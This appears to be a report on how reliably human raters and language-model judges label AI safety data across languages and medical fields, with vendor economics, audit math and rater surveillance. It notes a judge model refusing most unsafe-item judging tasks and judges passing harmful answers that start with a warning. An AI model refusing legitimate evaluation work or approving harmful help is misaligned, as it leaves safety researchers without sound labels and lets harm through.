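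Human labelling is slow, so many researchers have a language model judge the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a Singapore-led test that compared such a judge with human annotators on answers from two freely downloadable models in ten languages. Government AI institutes from several countries arranged the annotation.

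The judge and the humans disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin answers. Swahili was among the languages where they disagreed on 5% or less. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge accepted an answer because it began with a warning, even though it then gave harmful help. For example, a user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the test would need and advised him to consult a lawyer. The judge found this acceptable, but the human annotator thought the detail encouraged an invasion of privacy.

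Knowing the language wasn't always enough to decide a label. For Cantonese, a Canadian team wrote the test prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some requests meant to test misuse no longer did. Vendors therefore have to specify which country's law applies and find raters who know it.

Vij and colleagues had few annotators for most languages, and some of them changed their minds when they saw an item again. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used only one native speaker per language, who scored 400 answers for harm on a five-point scale. GPT-4o gave the same score to 85% of English answers, 81% of Chinese ones and 78% of Hindi ones. But weighted kappa, which gives credit for near misses, was similar in all three languages (0.72 to 0.75), so the drop in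 exact matches is only weak evidence that GPT-4o judged Hindi worse.

Less widely used languages may be harder for automatic judges. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes a comparison in which agreement between people and models averaged 0.49 when they chose between two answers and 0.31 when they scored one answer at a time, which is closer to how safety labelling is usually done. Agreement was especially low for Bengali and Odia.

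A rater who secretly asks a chatbot for safety labels could run into refusals, mostly on the harmful items, and might then guess. When Azime and colleagues tested possible judge models, Claude Fable 5 failed or refused to judge 71% of the items with unsafe prompts in African languages and 63% of those in English. For Gemini 3.8 Flash the figures were 36% and 5%, while GPT-5.6 Sol judged nearly everything.

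Azime and colleagues asked Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba speakers whether they agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol's labels. The speakers agreed in 87% to 96% of cases. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found that people who see a model's suggestion tend to move towards it.

Some published scores are not based on independent human judgment. *PolyGuard* (2025), which describes a filter for 17 languages, used GPT-4o to decide which prompts were unsafe in two of its test sets. It prepared two versions of the labels because GPT-4o's decisions depended on the instructions. If GPT-4o misread an idiom, a filter that made the same mistake would score better than one that read it correctly.

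Keyword matching is even cruder. *Protect* (2025), a paper on a commercial filter, reports that many labels in the public safety datasets it audited came from this method, which misses harmful content and also flags too much.

### What has changed since 2023

In 2023, researchers found that the safety training of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, transferred poorly to low-resource languages. Its safeguards failed on 79% of a standard set of harmful requests, according to *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026). The strongest models have since improved a great deal. In the AfriGuard tests, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 out of 100 for handling risk in African languages and 98.8 in English. These scores may be slightly too high, because the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, is from the same model family.

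Smaller and older models still lag badly. Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download, scored 32 in the African languages and 76 in English. Many filters also remain weak. In African languages, Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harm, while most of the other specialised filters tended to flag harmless content. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 300 publications that found a persistent and growing language gap in research on model safety.

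As the best models improve, their failures are likely to become rarer and less obvious. Almost any Swahili speaker can recognise a plainly dangerous reply, but a rater must also know medicine to catch a subtly wrong dose in a reply written in good Swahili.

### What clinicians add

Some of the best evidence on specialists' safety judgments comes from mental health, and not all of it favours experts. The three psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues agreed poorly when scoring AI answers, even after a 90-minute group practice session. They agreed less about how likely or severe any harm would be than about how well an answer reflected the user's feelings.

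Part of their disagreement came from one psychiatrist's scoring rule. This psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers 2 out of 5 for how clearly they stated the limits of an AI, and explained that only an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional, deserved a high score. The same psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that a colleague gave a 4. Averaging those scores to 3 would match neither standard. A buyer could settle which standard applies in its guidelines, along with whether a chatbot should give parents dosage information at all.

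People with less training can agree on ratings when the guidelines are clear. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for judging replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Human raters then reached substantial agreement. They were apparently not specialists, since the paper lists expert raters as a future improvement. Their agreement shows that they understood the criteria the same way, but not that they would notice a danger the clinicians had left out.

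*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares experts and lay raters more directly. In some conversations, one crowd worker read a reply as dismissive while another read it as validating, but no two experts disagreed that way about the same conversations. The researchers chose these conversations as illustrations, and they were measuring empathy, not safety. Still, someone who mistakes a dismissive reply for a supportive one could easily misjudge its effect on a person in distress.

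Models also rate replies differently from specialists, sometimes more harshly and sometimes more leniently. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), the most common disagreement was over replies that clinicians rated as best practice and an automatic judge gave the worst rating, "High Potential for Harm". Four such judges agreed well with each other, at 0.78 on a reliability scale where 1 is perfect, so a buyer who relied on agreement alone might have trusted them over the clinicians. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health* (2025) found that models gave chatbot replies systematically higher scores than human experts did. A vendor whose raters copy a chatbot therefore can't assume that the labels will err on the side of caution.

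A high percentage of matching verdicts can also hide weak agreement. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared two experts' verdicts on 100 counselling dialogues with a model's. The experts matched the model in 78% to 87% of cases, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39 because most of the dialogues were harmful.

In general medicine, *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) had medical students, medical experts and AI researchers look for false statements in AI answers. General practitioners recruited through Prolific at $130 an hour then adjudicated their judgments. How far the adjudicators can be trusted therefore depends partly on how well Prolific checks the people in its expert category.

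None of these studies asks clinicians and lay raters to label the same answers as safe or dangerous, and none covers biology. A lay rater judging biology answers would face a problem similar to the one with the paracetamol dose. An answer about growing bacteria might be ordinary textbook material or might supply a missing step in something dangerous, and a person without training can't tell which from how alarming it sounds. Lay raters could therefore miss dangerous answers and flag harmless ones, but this is an inference from other fields.

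### When testers find nothing

A red-team tester has to write requests clear enough to test the model, and also has to recognise a bad answer. A tester who doesn't know the safe dose of paracetamol may not notice that an answer about it is dangerous, and so move on to the next question.

If q is the share of test questions that a model answers dangerously, s is the chance that a tester recognises such an answer, and n is the number of questions, then

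P(no failures found) = (1 − q × s)^n

Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 2% of Swahili medical questions and testers ask 200 of them. Testers who recognise every dangerous answer would have about a 2% chance of finding none. Testers who recognise one in ten would have a 67% chance of finding none. If the testers found none, the developer could be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous answers was below about 1.5% with the first group, but only that it was below about 15% with the second.

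Hiring more testers with the same gap in their knowledge helps little, because all of them will overlook the same answers. The developer can estimate s by planting some answers with known faults among the real ones and counting how many the testers report. This works like a gold question, but it measures only the testers' ability to recognise failures, not their ability to write good questions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns, in general terms, that finding no risks in testing doesn't necessarily mean the risks are low. It adds that a team's make-up and instructions can significantly affect the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier exercises by whether the testers were red-teaming specialists, experts in a field, crowd workers or members of the public. These groups have different strengths. For example, a specialist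 who is good at getting past safeguards may know no medicine, while a doctor may be reluctant to press a chatbot that has refused once.

Formal qualifications matter less for some tests. *Going PLACES* (2026) recruited community members in the Global South to look for harmful output from image generators, on the grounds that standard methods fail to capture local harms. Their qualification was knowing the local food, art, customs and mixed language. Ordinary users may also ask questions that a doctor would not think of, so a team of verified paediatricians could miss failures that a worried parent would find.

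Some projects combine local and professional knowledge. *Amplify Initiative* (2025) trained African experts to write test questions in their own fields. Anyanwu and colleagues report that 155 of them wrote 8,091 questions in seven languages. The project defined an expert as someone with some professional or academic expertise and, if possible, practical experience. This definition covers both a senior nurse and a recent public health graduate, who would probably notice different things.

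### Questions that nobody thought to ask

Qualified testers are scarce in many languages, so researchers often translate English questions or have a model write new ones. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out that translated tests cover the same kinds of harm as their English source. Anyanwu and colleagues wrote 228 of their 400 requests from scratch because existing English collections didn't adequately cover Nigerian situations, such as political rumours on local social media.

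The same gap can carry over into training. *SEA-Guard* (2026) reports that many multilingual filters learn from translated data, which often leaves out Southeast Asian food, traditions and history, and that these filters perform weakly on such topics. Tasawong and colleagues found that 48% of the words in their students' prompts, including "Songkran" and "laksa", did not appear in a general set from English sources. The students' set was also about five times as large, so it would contain more new words anyway.

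A model's knowledge and refusals limit the test questions it can write. Azime and colleagues used Grok 3 because several other models lacked current knowledge of the countries or refused to write about sensitive subjects. Native speakers then checked whether each scenario was plausible and culturally authentic. This check can remove bad scenarios, but a checker who sees only the model's list has no reason to mention a local scam that isn't on it.

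Model-written questions may also be too alike, as the summaries crowd workers got from ChatGPT were. None of these datasets includes a measure of how much its method of writing questions left out. A developer could measure this by asking a few local experts to write questions before they see the model's, then counting how many of the experts' topics the model missed.

Automatic tools can narrow a dataset even when people write the labels. Researchers interviewed for *Think Outside the Data* (2025) often used sentiment and toxicity software to find negative posts, so that their few annotators had less to read. If the software misses a post containing a local insult, even annotators who know the language well never see it.

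### The comparison that would settle it

None of these studies compares raters with verified skills to raters with only claimed skills on the same safety items. Native speakers and clinicians often judge differently from models, and sometimes from lay people, but these differences don't show how much harm unverified raters do in a vendor's workforce. Some unverified raters are competent, and reviewers may catch some of the bad work. There are strong theoretical reasons to think that unverified raters weaken safety data, but the size of the effect is unknown.

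A buyer could compare verified and unverified raters with a small experiment. A trusted panel would choose 100 harmful Swahili messages and 100 harmless ones that look alarming, and the buyer would send them to both groups as ordinary work. If verified raters missed 10% of the harmful messages and unverified raters missed 25%, the difference would be too large to put down to chance. The buyer should separately count harmless messages marked as harmful, since a group that marked all 200 messages as harmful would miss nothing.

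## Who has an interest in strict checks, and who bears the cost?

An experiment with 200 Swahili messages would cost a buyer little, but few people in the trade have a strong reason to run it. Vendors earn money by delivering batches on time, and each extra check takes staff time, turns away some applicants and delays the batch. If the buyer can't tell a doctor's comparison from a guess, the vendor pays for the check and gets nothing in return.

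Buyers want good data, but the manager who orders it also has a deadline, and if a batch fails an audit, the team has nothing to train on. A careless buyer may also suffer little from bad data. If the chatbot later recommends an overdose, the people harmed are a child and its parents, who had no part in the contract.

Applicants can get more work by claiming more skills. Raters who really have those skills would gain from accurate checks, because impostors compete with them for tasks. According to 虎嗅网, managers on Katya's second project at Mercor would announce new work half an hour ahead, and everyone in the Slack channel rushed to grab it before it ran out. Any task an impostor took left less work for qualified raters.

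### How cheap data can drive out good data

Suppose one Swahili comparison is worth $10 to the buyer if a verified doctor makes it, and $2 if a fluent speaker with no medical training does. A careful vendor spends $6 on each comparison and a careless one spends $1.50. If the buyer can't tell their work apart, the most it should pay is the average value:

highest sensible price = 10v + 2(1 − v)

Here v is the share of comparisons on the market that doctors made. If v is 80%, the buyer can pay up to $8.40, and both vendors make a profit. If v falls to 40%, the limit is $5.20, which is less than the careful vendor's costs. That vendor either leaves the market or drops its own checks, so v falls further, until the buyer can find only $2 comparisons. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the example of used cars whose faults only the seller knows.

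Offering a higher price doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a careless vendor can charge the doctor's price for the fluent speaker's work.

The need for repeat business restrains vendors, because losing one large customer would hurt them and buyers can act quickly. Meta paused all its work with Mercor after a data breach in 2026, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. That breach became public within weeks, but a developer might never trace a wrong dose in Swahili back to the batch of data that caused it.

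### Audits and contract terms

The most direct remedy is for the buyer's own experts to re-rate a sample of each batch without seeing the vendor's answers, which could sway them.

Good doctors disagree too, so the buyer has to allow for some disagreement. Suppose its experts would disagree with a careful vendor's raters on 10% of comparisons and with a careless vendor's on 20%. The buyer rechecks 200 comparisons out of 10,000 and rejects the batch if 30 or more differ. It would wrongly reject a careful vendor's batch about 2% of the time and accept a careless vendor's about 3% of the time. At five minutes per comparison, the recheck would take less than 17 hours and, even at $100 an hour, cost under $1,700, or about 2% of an $80,000 order.

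A random sample is much less likely to catch unqualified raters if their mistakes are concentrated in a few comparisons. Suppose only one comparison in ten depends on a medical fact, and unqualified raters differ from the experts on half of those but on only 10% of the rest. They would then differ on 14% overall, and their batch would pass the same audit more than 60% of the time. The buyer could instead have a doctor pick out comparisons in which the two answers give different medical advice, and draw the whole sample from those. Unqualified raters would then differ from the experts on about 100 of the 200, compared with 20 for careful raters.

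Auditing takes far fewer people than producing the data, so even a buyer that hired a vendor because it had no Swahili-speaking doctor may be able to find enough auditors. For most languages in MENLO, Meta hired one expert per language to check the work of a much larger group. Two doctors whom a Tanzanian medical association can vouch for might be enough for the paracetamol project, and several buyers could share them.

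Buyers also need to know which comparisons came from which rater. Suppose a rater with a forged medical licence made 800 of the 10,000 comparisons. If every record carries its rater's code number, the buyer can remove those 800 and keep the rest. Without code numbers, the buyer has to keep everything, throw everything away or pay for a much larger recheck. The vendor can withhold the raters' names, because the buyer needs only each rater's code, the checks the rater passed, their dates and who carried them out.

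A small penalty may not outweigh the savings from skipping checks. At $8 per comparison, the order is worth $80,000, and the careless vendor saves $45,000 by not hiring doctors. If the contract lets the buyer withhold 20% after a failed audit, the vendor has a 97% chance of losing $16,000. That is an expected loss of about $15,500, which still leaves the vendor more than $29,000 ahead. If the buyer can refuse to pay for the whole batch, the expected loss rises to $77,600 and cheating is no longer profitable. A careful vendor would want some protection from that clause, such as the right to a second sample, because it will occasionally fail an audit too.

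The vendor may pass such a penalty on to its raters by withholding their pay or by banning anyone who disagrees with the buyer's experts. A Swahili-speaking doctor could lose her job for correctly disagreeing with an expert. A contract can reduce this risk by sending disputed answers to a third expert and by requiring the vendor to pay raters for work they did in good faith.

### How little researchers report about raters

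Buyers who read published research to learn how others check their raters will often find nothing about it. *Who Annotates in NLP* measured how often papers omit such details. The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of papers from major language-technology conferences and one journal, published between 2018 and 2025, for 34 terms such as "human evaluation". They found 1,995 candidates, of which 1,603 described at least one task done by people. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, to read each paper in full and record 26 categories of information about each of the 2,667 tasks.

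Expertise was the detail that papers reported most reliably of the three that matter most here:

| Detail about the raters | Share of tasks for which the paper reported it |
|---|---|
| Expertise | 86.5% |
| Language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training | 18.7% |

To test the model, the researchers compared its answers with answers people had agreed on for 72 tasks in 41 other papers. At least two people had read each paper, and a third settled any remaining disputes. The model's agreement with those answers was 0.606 (Krippendorff's alpha), while the people's agreement with each other before settling their differences was 0.585. The model therefore did about as well as a person on a task that people found hard, so the percentages could easily be off by several points.

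The test set also underrepresented the most relevant papers. Only four of its 41 papers (about 10%) dealt with open-ended text generation, the field closest to rating chatbot answers, compared with about 44% of the main collection.

Researchers may check their raters' qualifications without mentioning it in the paper. A team in Warsaw whose raters are colleagues may see no need to say that they read Polish. A paper can also report that its raters were doctors without saying whether anyone checked their licences, so the 86.5% isn't the share of tasks with verified experts. Reporting has improved over the years, but language proficiency and training were among the details most often missing from studies that evaluate models, which resemble safety rating more closely than most of the other work.

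None of this evidence measures data vendors directly. Academic authors have reviewers who can ask them for details, and since the early 2020s many have had to fill in a checklist about their research practices. A vendor selling a private batch of data has no reviewer unless the buyer acts as one.

Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* lists questions that buyers should ask before choosing a vendor. Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, and it released the list as a draft for public comment. The questions cover what experience and expertise the workers have, whether it matches the task, how the vendor recruits and trains them, how it assesses whether they understand the task, and how often it checks their work. They also cover whether the vendor ever withholds wages, whether it records keystrokes, and how many workers left or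 lost their jobs in the past year.

The draft is mostly about working conditions. It includes a question for buyers to ask about the workers' expertise, but none about how the vendor confirmed it. A vendor that had read only the workers' CVs could answer "licensed doctors" in good faith. It would be better for buyers to ask how many applicants claimed a medical licence, how many of those licences the vendor confirmed with a regulator, and how many raters it later removed or reinstated.

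The draft's advice on working conditions also affects data quality. It suggests buyers adjust productivity targets to the time tasks actually take, which would help a doctor who stops to look up a dose.

### What the checks cost raters

The Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, gives a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. The report also lists unpaid training among the reasons workers struggled for money.

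A union has an interest in publicising bad conditions, and unhappy workers may be more likely to answer its survey. Still, it should worry buyers too that 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Better entry tests would do little to help a worker whose vendor moves them to an unfamiliar subject the following week.

Entry tests can also take a lot of raters' time. A rater who takes a two-hour unpaid test at each of five vendors spends ten hours, worth $150 at the median wage in the union's survey, before earning anything. Secrecy rules make this worse, because a rater who can't describe past work has to prove the same skill to each new vendor. If vendors accepted each other's confirmed test results, a Swahili-speaking doctor would need to take a medical test only once.

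Monitoring affects raters after they start work. 虎嗅网 describes Chris, a television writer who worked for Mercor while the program Insightful timed him to the second. Time it classed as unproductive could come off his pay, and if he typed nothing for several minutes, he got a message asking whether he had been working. A doctor closely reading two long answers would also type nothing for several minutes while working.

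Chris had seen colleagues mention in the chat that a hard task had run over time, and they were gone the next day. He began switching Insightful off while he read the instructions, and he kept working unpaid when he ran over the limit. This also makes the timing records wrong, so a manager who sees that Chris finished in the allotted time may conclude that the limit was generous and shorten it.

In Europe, two research groups, DiPLab and Reversing.Works, published a report in October 2026 based on 35 interviews with people who had worked for Outlier. According to *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026), an article about the report in the Italian magazine IrpiMedia, tasks usually had a time limit of about twenty minutes, and workers who ran over received half pay. Most interviewees had university degrees. They earned an average of around €1,200 a month, about 30% below the cost of living where they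 lived.

A rater can also lose work because of someone else's mistake. In June 2025 Business Insider found dozens of Scale AI's internal files in public Google Docs. One spreadsheet listed nearly 1,000 contractors whom the company had "mistakenly banned". TechRepublic reports that other files, with titles such as "Good and Bad Folks", showed workers' personal email addresses beside labels such as "cheating". Anyone with the link could read the files, and some could be edited, so many people besides the manager who made a wrong accusation could have seen it.

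Calculating an error rate from the list of mistaken bans would require the total number of bans. The list also includes only mistakes that somebody at the company noticed, so it would leave out a banned rater who never got a reply.

Vendors have a reason to tolerate wrongful bans. A vendor that bans one of 5,000 English-speaking generalists by mistake can replace that person within a day, whereas keeping an impostor risks angering a customer. The banned rater may lose their only income, as Chris would have done, but that loss doesn't appear in the vendor's accounts. An appeal with a human reviewer takes a little of the vendor's staff time, so buyers may have to ask for one in the contract. Partnership on AI's draft advises buyers to settle before work starts how workers can raise complaints and who will handle them.

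### Face scans, recordings and lawsuits

A vendor that verifies people remotely has to collect material that could harm them if it leaked. People suing Mercor say such a leak happened there in spring 2026. ClaimDepot's *Mercor Data Breach* reports that the hacking group Lapsus$ offered four terabytes of Mercor's data for sale on 30 March. A spokesperson confirmed a security incident and said Mercor had acted to contain it, but the company hadn't said which kinds of personal data were involved.

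Hausfeld, one of the law firms suing Mercor, says in *Mercor Data Breach* that the company kept recorded AI interviews, face measurements, background checks, bank details and screenshots from workers' own computers in one place. It alleges that the hackers got in through LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to language models. Another suit alleges that the breach affected more than 40,000 people, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. Bindley (2026), in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, counted at least seven class actions by late April. The claims about the breach come from plaintiffs and hackers, who both have reasons to make it sound large.

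If the claims are right, the damage could last for years, because people can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password. An impostor could also use the stolen material to fool other vendors, since a passport scan, a recorded interview and a set of face images are what someone needs to pass as a real doctor. The data collected for one vendor's strict checks could therefore weaken the checks at other vendors.

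Some of the suits concern what Mercor did with the information before the breach. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* describes claims that the company shared background checks with partners in violation of federal rules, passed monitoring data to clients and used recorded interviews to train AI models. A buyer that demands proof of raters' qualifications could encourage the first two practices, but it doesn't need the documents themselves. A dated statement that a named regulator confirmed the licence would be enough, and the vendor could delete most of the files once it no longer needed them for disputes.

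The complaints that noyb filed in Europe against Scale AI cover repeated face checks. According to Rijo, they also allege that advertising and analytics tools tracked raters at work, and that Scale never answered raters' requests for their own data. Scale has no main office in the European Union, so no single regulator takes the lead, and the four authorities could reach different conclusions.

According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the French complaint alleges that a program called Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input. The Dutch one says that a worker's connection records from May 2026 showed links to trackers from LinkedIn, Google and others. Northeastern University researchers tested nine workplace monitoring platforms and found that all nine sent identifying details about workers to outside companies, including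 Facebook and Microsoft. This suggests that such sharing is common in monitoring software, whatever regulators decide about Outlier.

Scale denies the allegations and says that raters consent. It told Reuters that it uses these tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. It added that raters switch on the separate screen-recording tool themselves. Other companies that use Insightful say they need it to record hours correctly and to stop raters from using AI.

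Much of this defence is reasonable. People do sell accounts, Scale has had to deal with large amounts of spam, and some raters do hand their work to chatbots. A vendor that ignored all this would be misleading its customers. But the defence fits some tools better than others. A repeated face check can expose a sold account, while it is hard to see how a LinkedIn tracker helps anyone know who is rating. Consent is also a weaker argument when refusing means losing the work. Scale's privacy policy says that raters may, "under certain circumstances", have a choice of how they verify themselves, which would answer part of this objection if the choice were widely available.

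Raters don't always have the means to challenge a vendor. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, cites a 2024 Intercept Brasil investigation, which found that one crowdwork platform used by Google made workers give up their right to collective legal action. A rater who lost $300 in withheld pay would be unlikely to sue alone.

### Competent raters without papers

Every check turns away some people who could do the work, and the effect depends on how many qualified people apply. Suppose a vendor needs 20 raters, and its document checks exclude 40% of qualified applicants because their passport has expired, their university doesn't answer letters or their name differs between two certificates. If 2,000 qualified English speakers apply, the vendor still has 1,200 to choose from, but if only 25 qualified Zarma speakers apply, 15 remain and the project is five people short.

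The vendor can't just drop the checks for Zarma, because rare skills tend to attract the highest share of impostors. Projects in low-resource languages therefore most need careful checks, and they are also harmed most when those checks reject qualified people. Speakers of these languages may also struggle to contest a rejection. GIZ (2026), a report by Germany's development agency on data workers in Asia and Africa, describes regions with few jobs, high youth unemployment and weak legal protection.

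The vendor could test language skills directly and ask for fewer documents, which would also leave it with fewer passport scans that could leak. A twenty-minute conversation with a trusted speaker is better evidence of someone's Zarma than a passport from Niger, where many people speak other languages at home. A short paid trial, marked by a trusted speaker, would also test reading. The vendor would still need some proof of identity to pay people and to stop banned raters from returning, but if an applicant's papers are out of date, a local organisation that knows them could perhaps vouch for them.

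Medical expertise is harder to verify, because few vendors would accept a neighbour's word that somebody is a doctor, nor should they. But one person doesn't have to supply both skills. A Zarma speaker with no medical training could write down in French which drug and dose each answer recommends, and any paediatrician with a confirmed licence who reads French could judge whether the dose is safe. The only scarce people the vendor would need are the Zarma speakers. A second Zarma speaker should check the first one's summary, since a mistake there would mislead even an excellent doctor.

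This division suits questions about doses, because a number stays the same in translation. Threats and jokes are much harder to handle this way, because the person who summarises the message has already decided how to interpret it.
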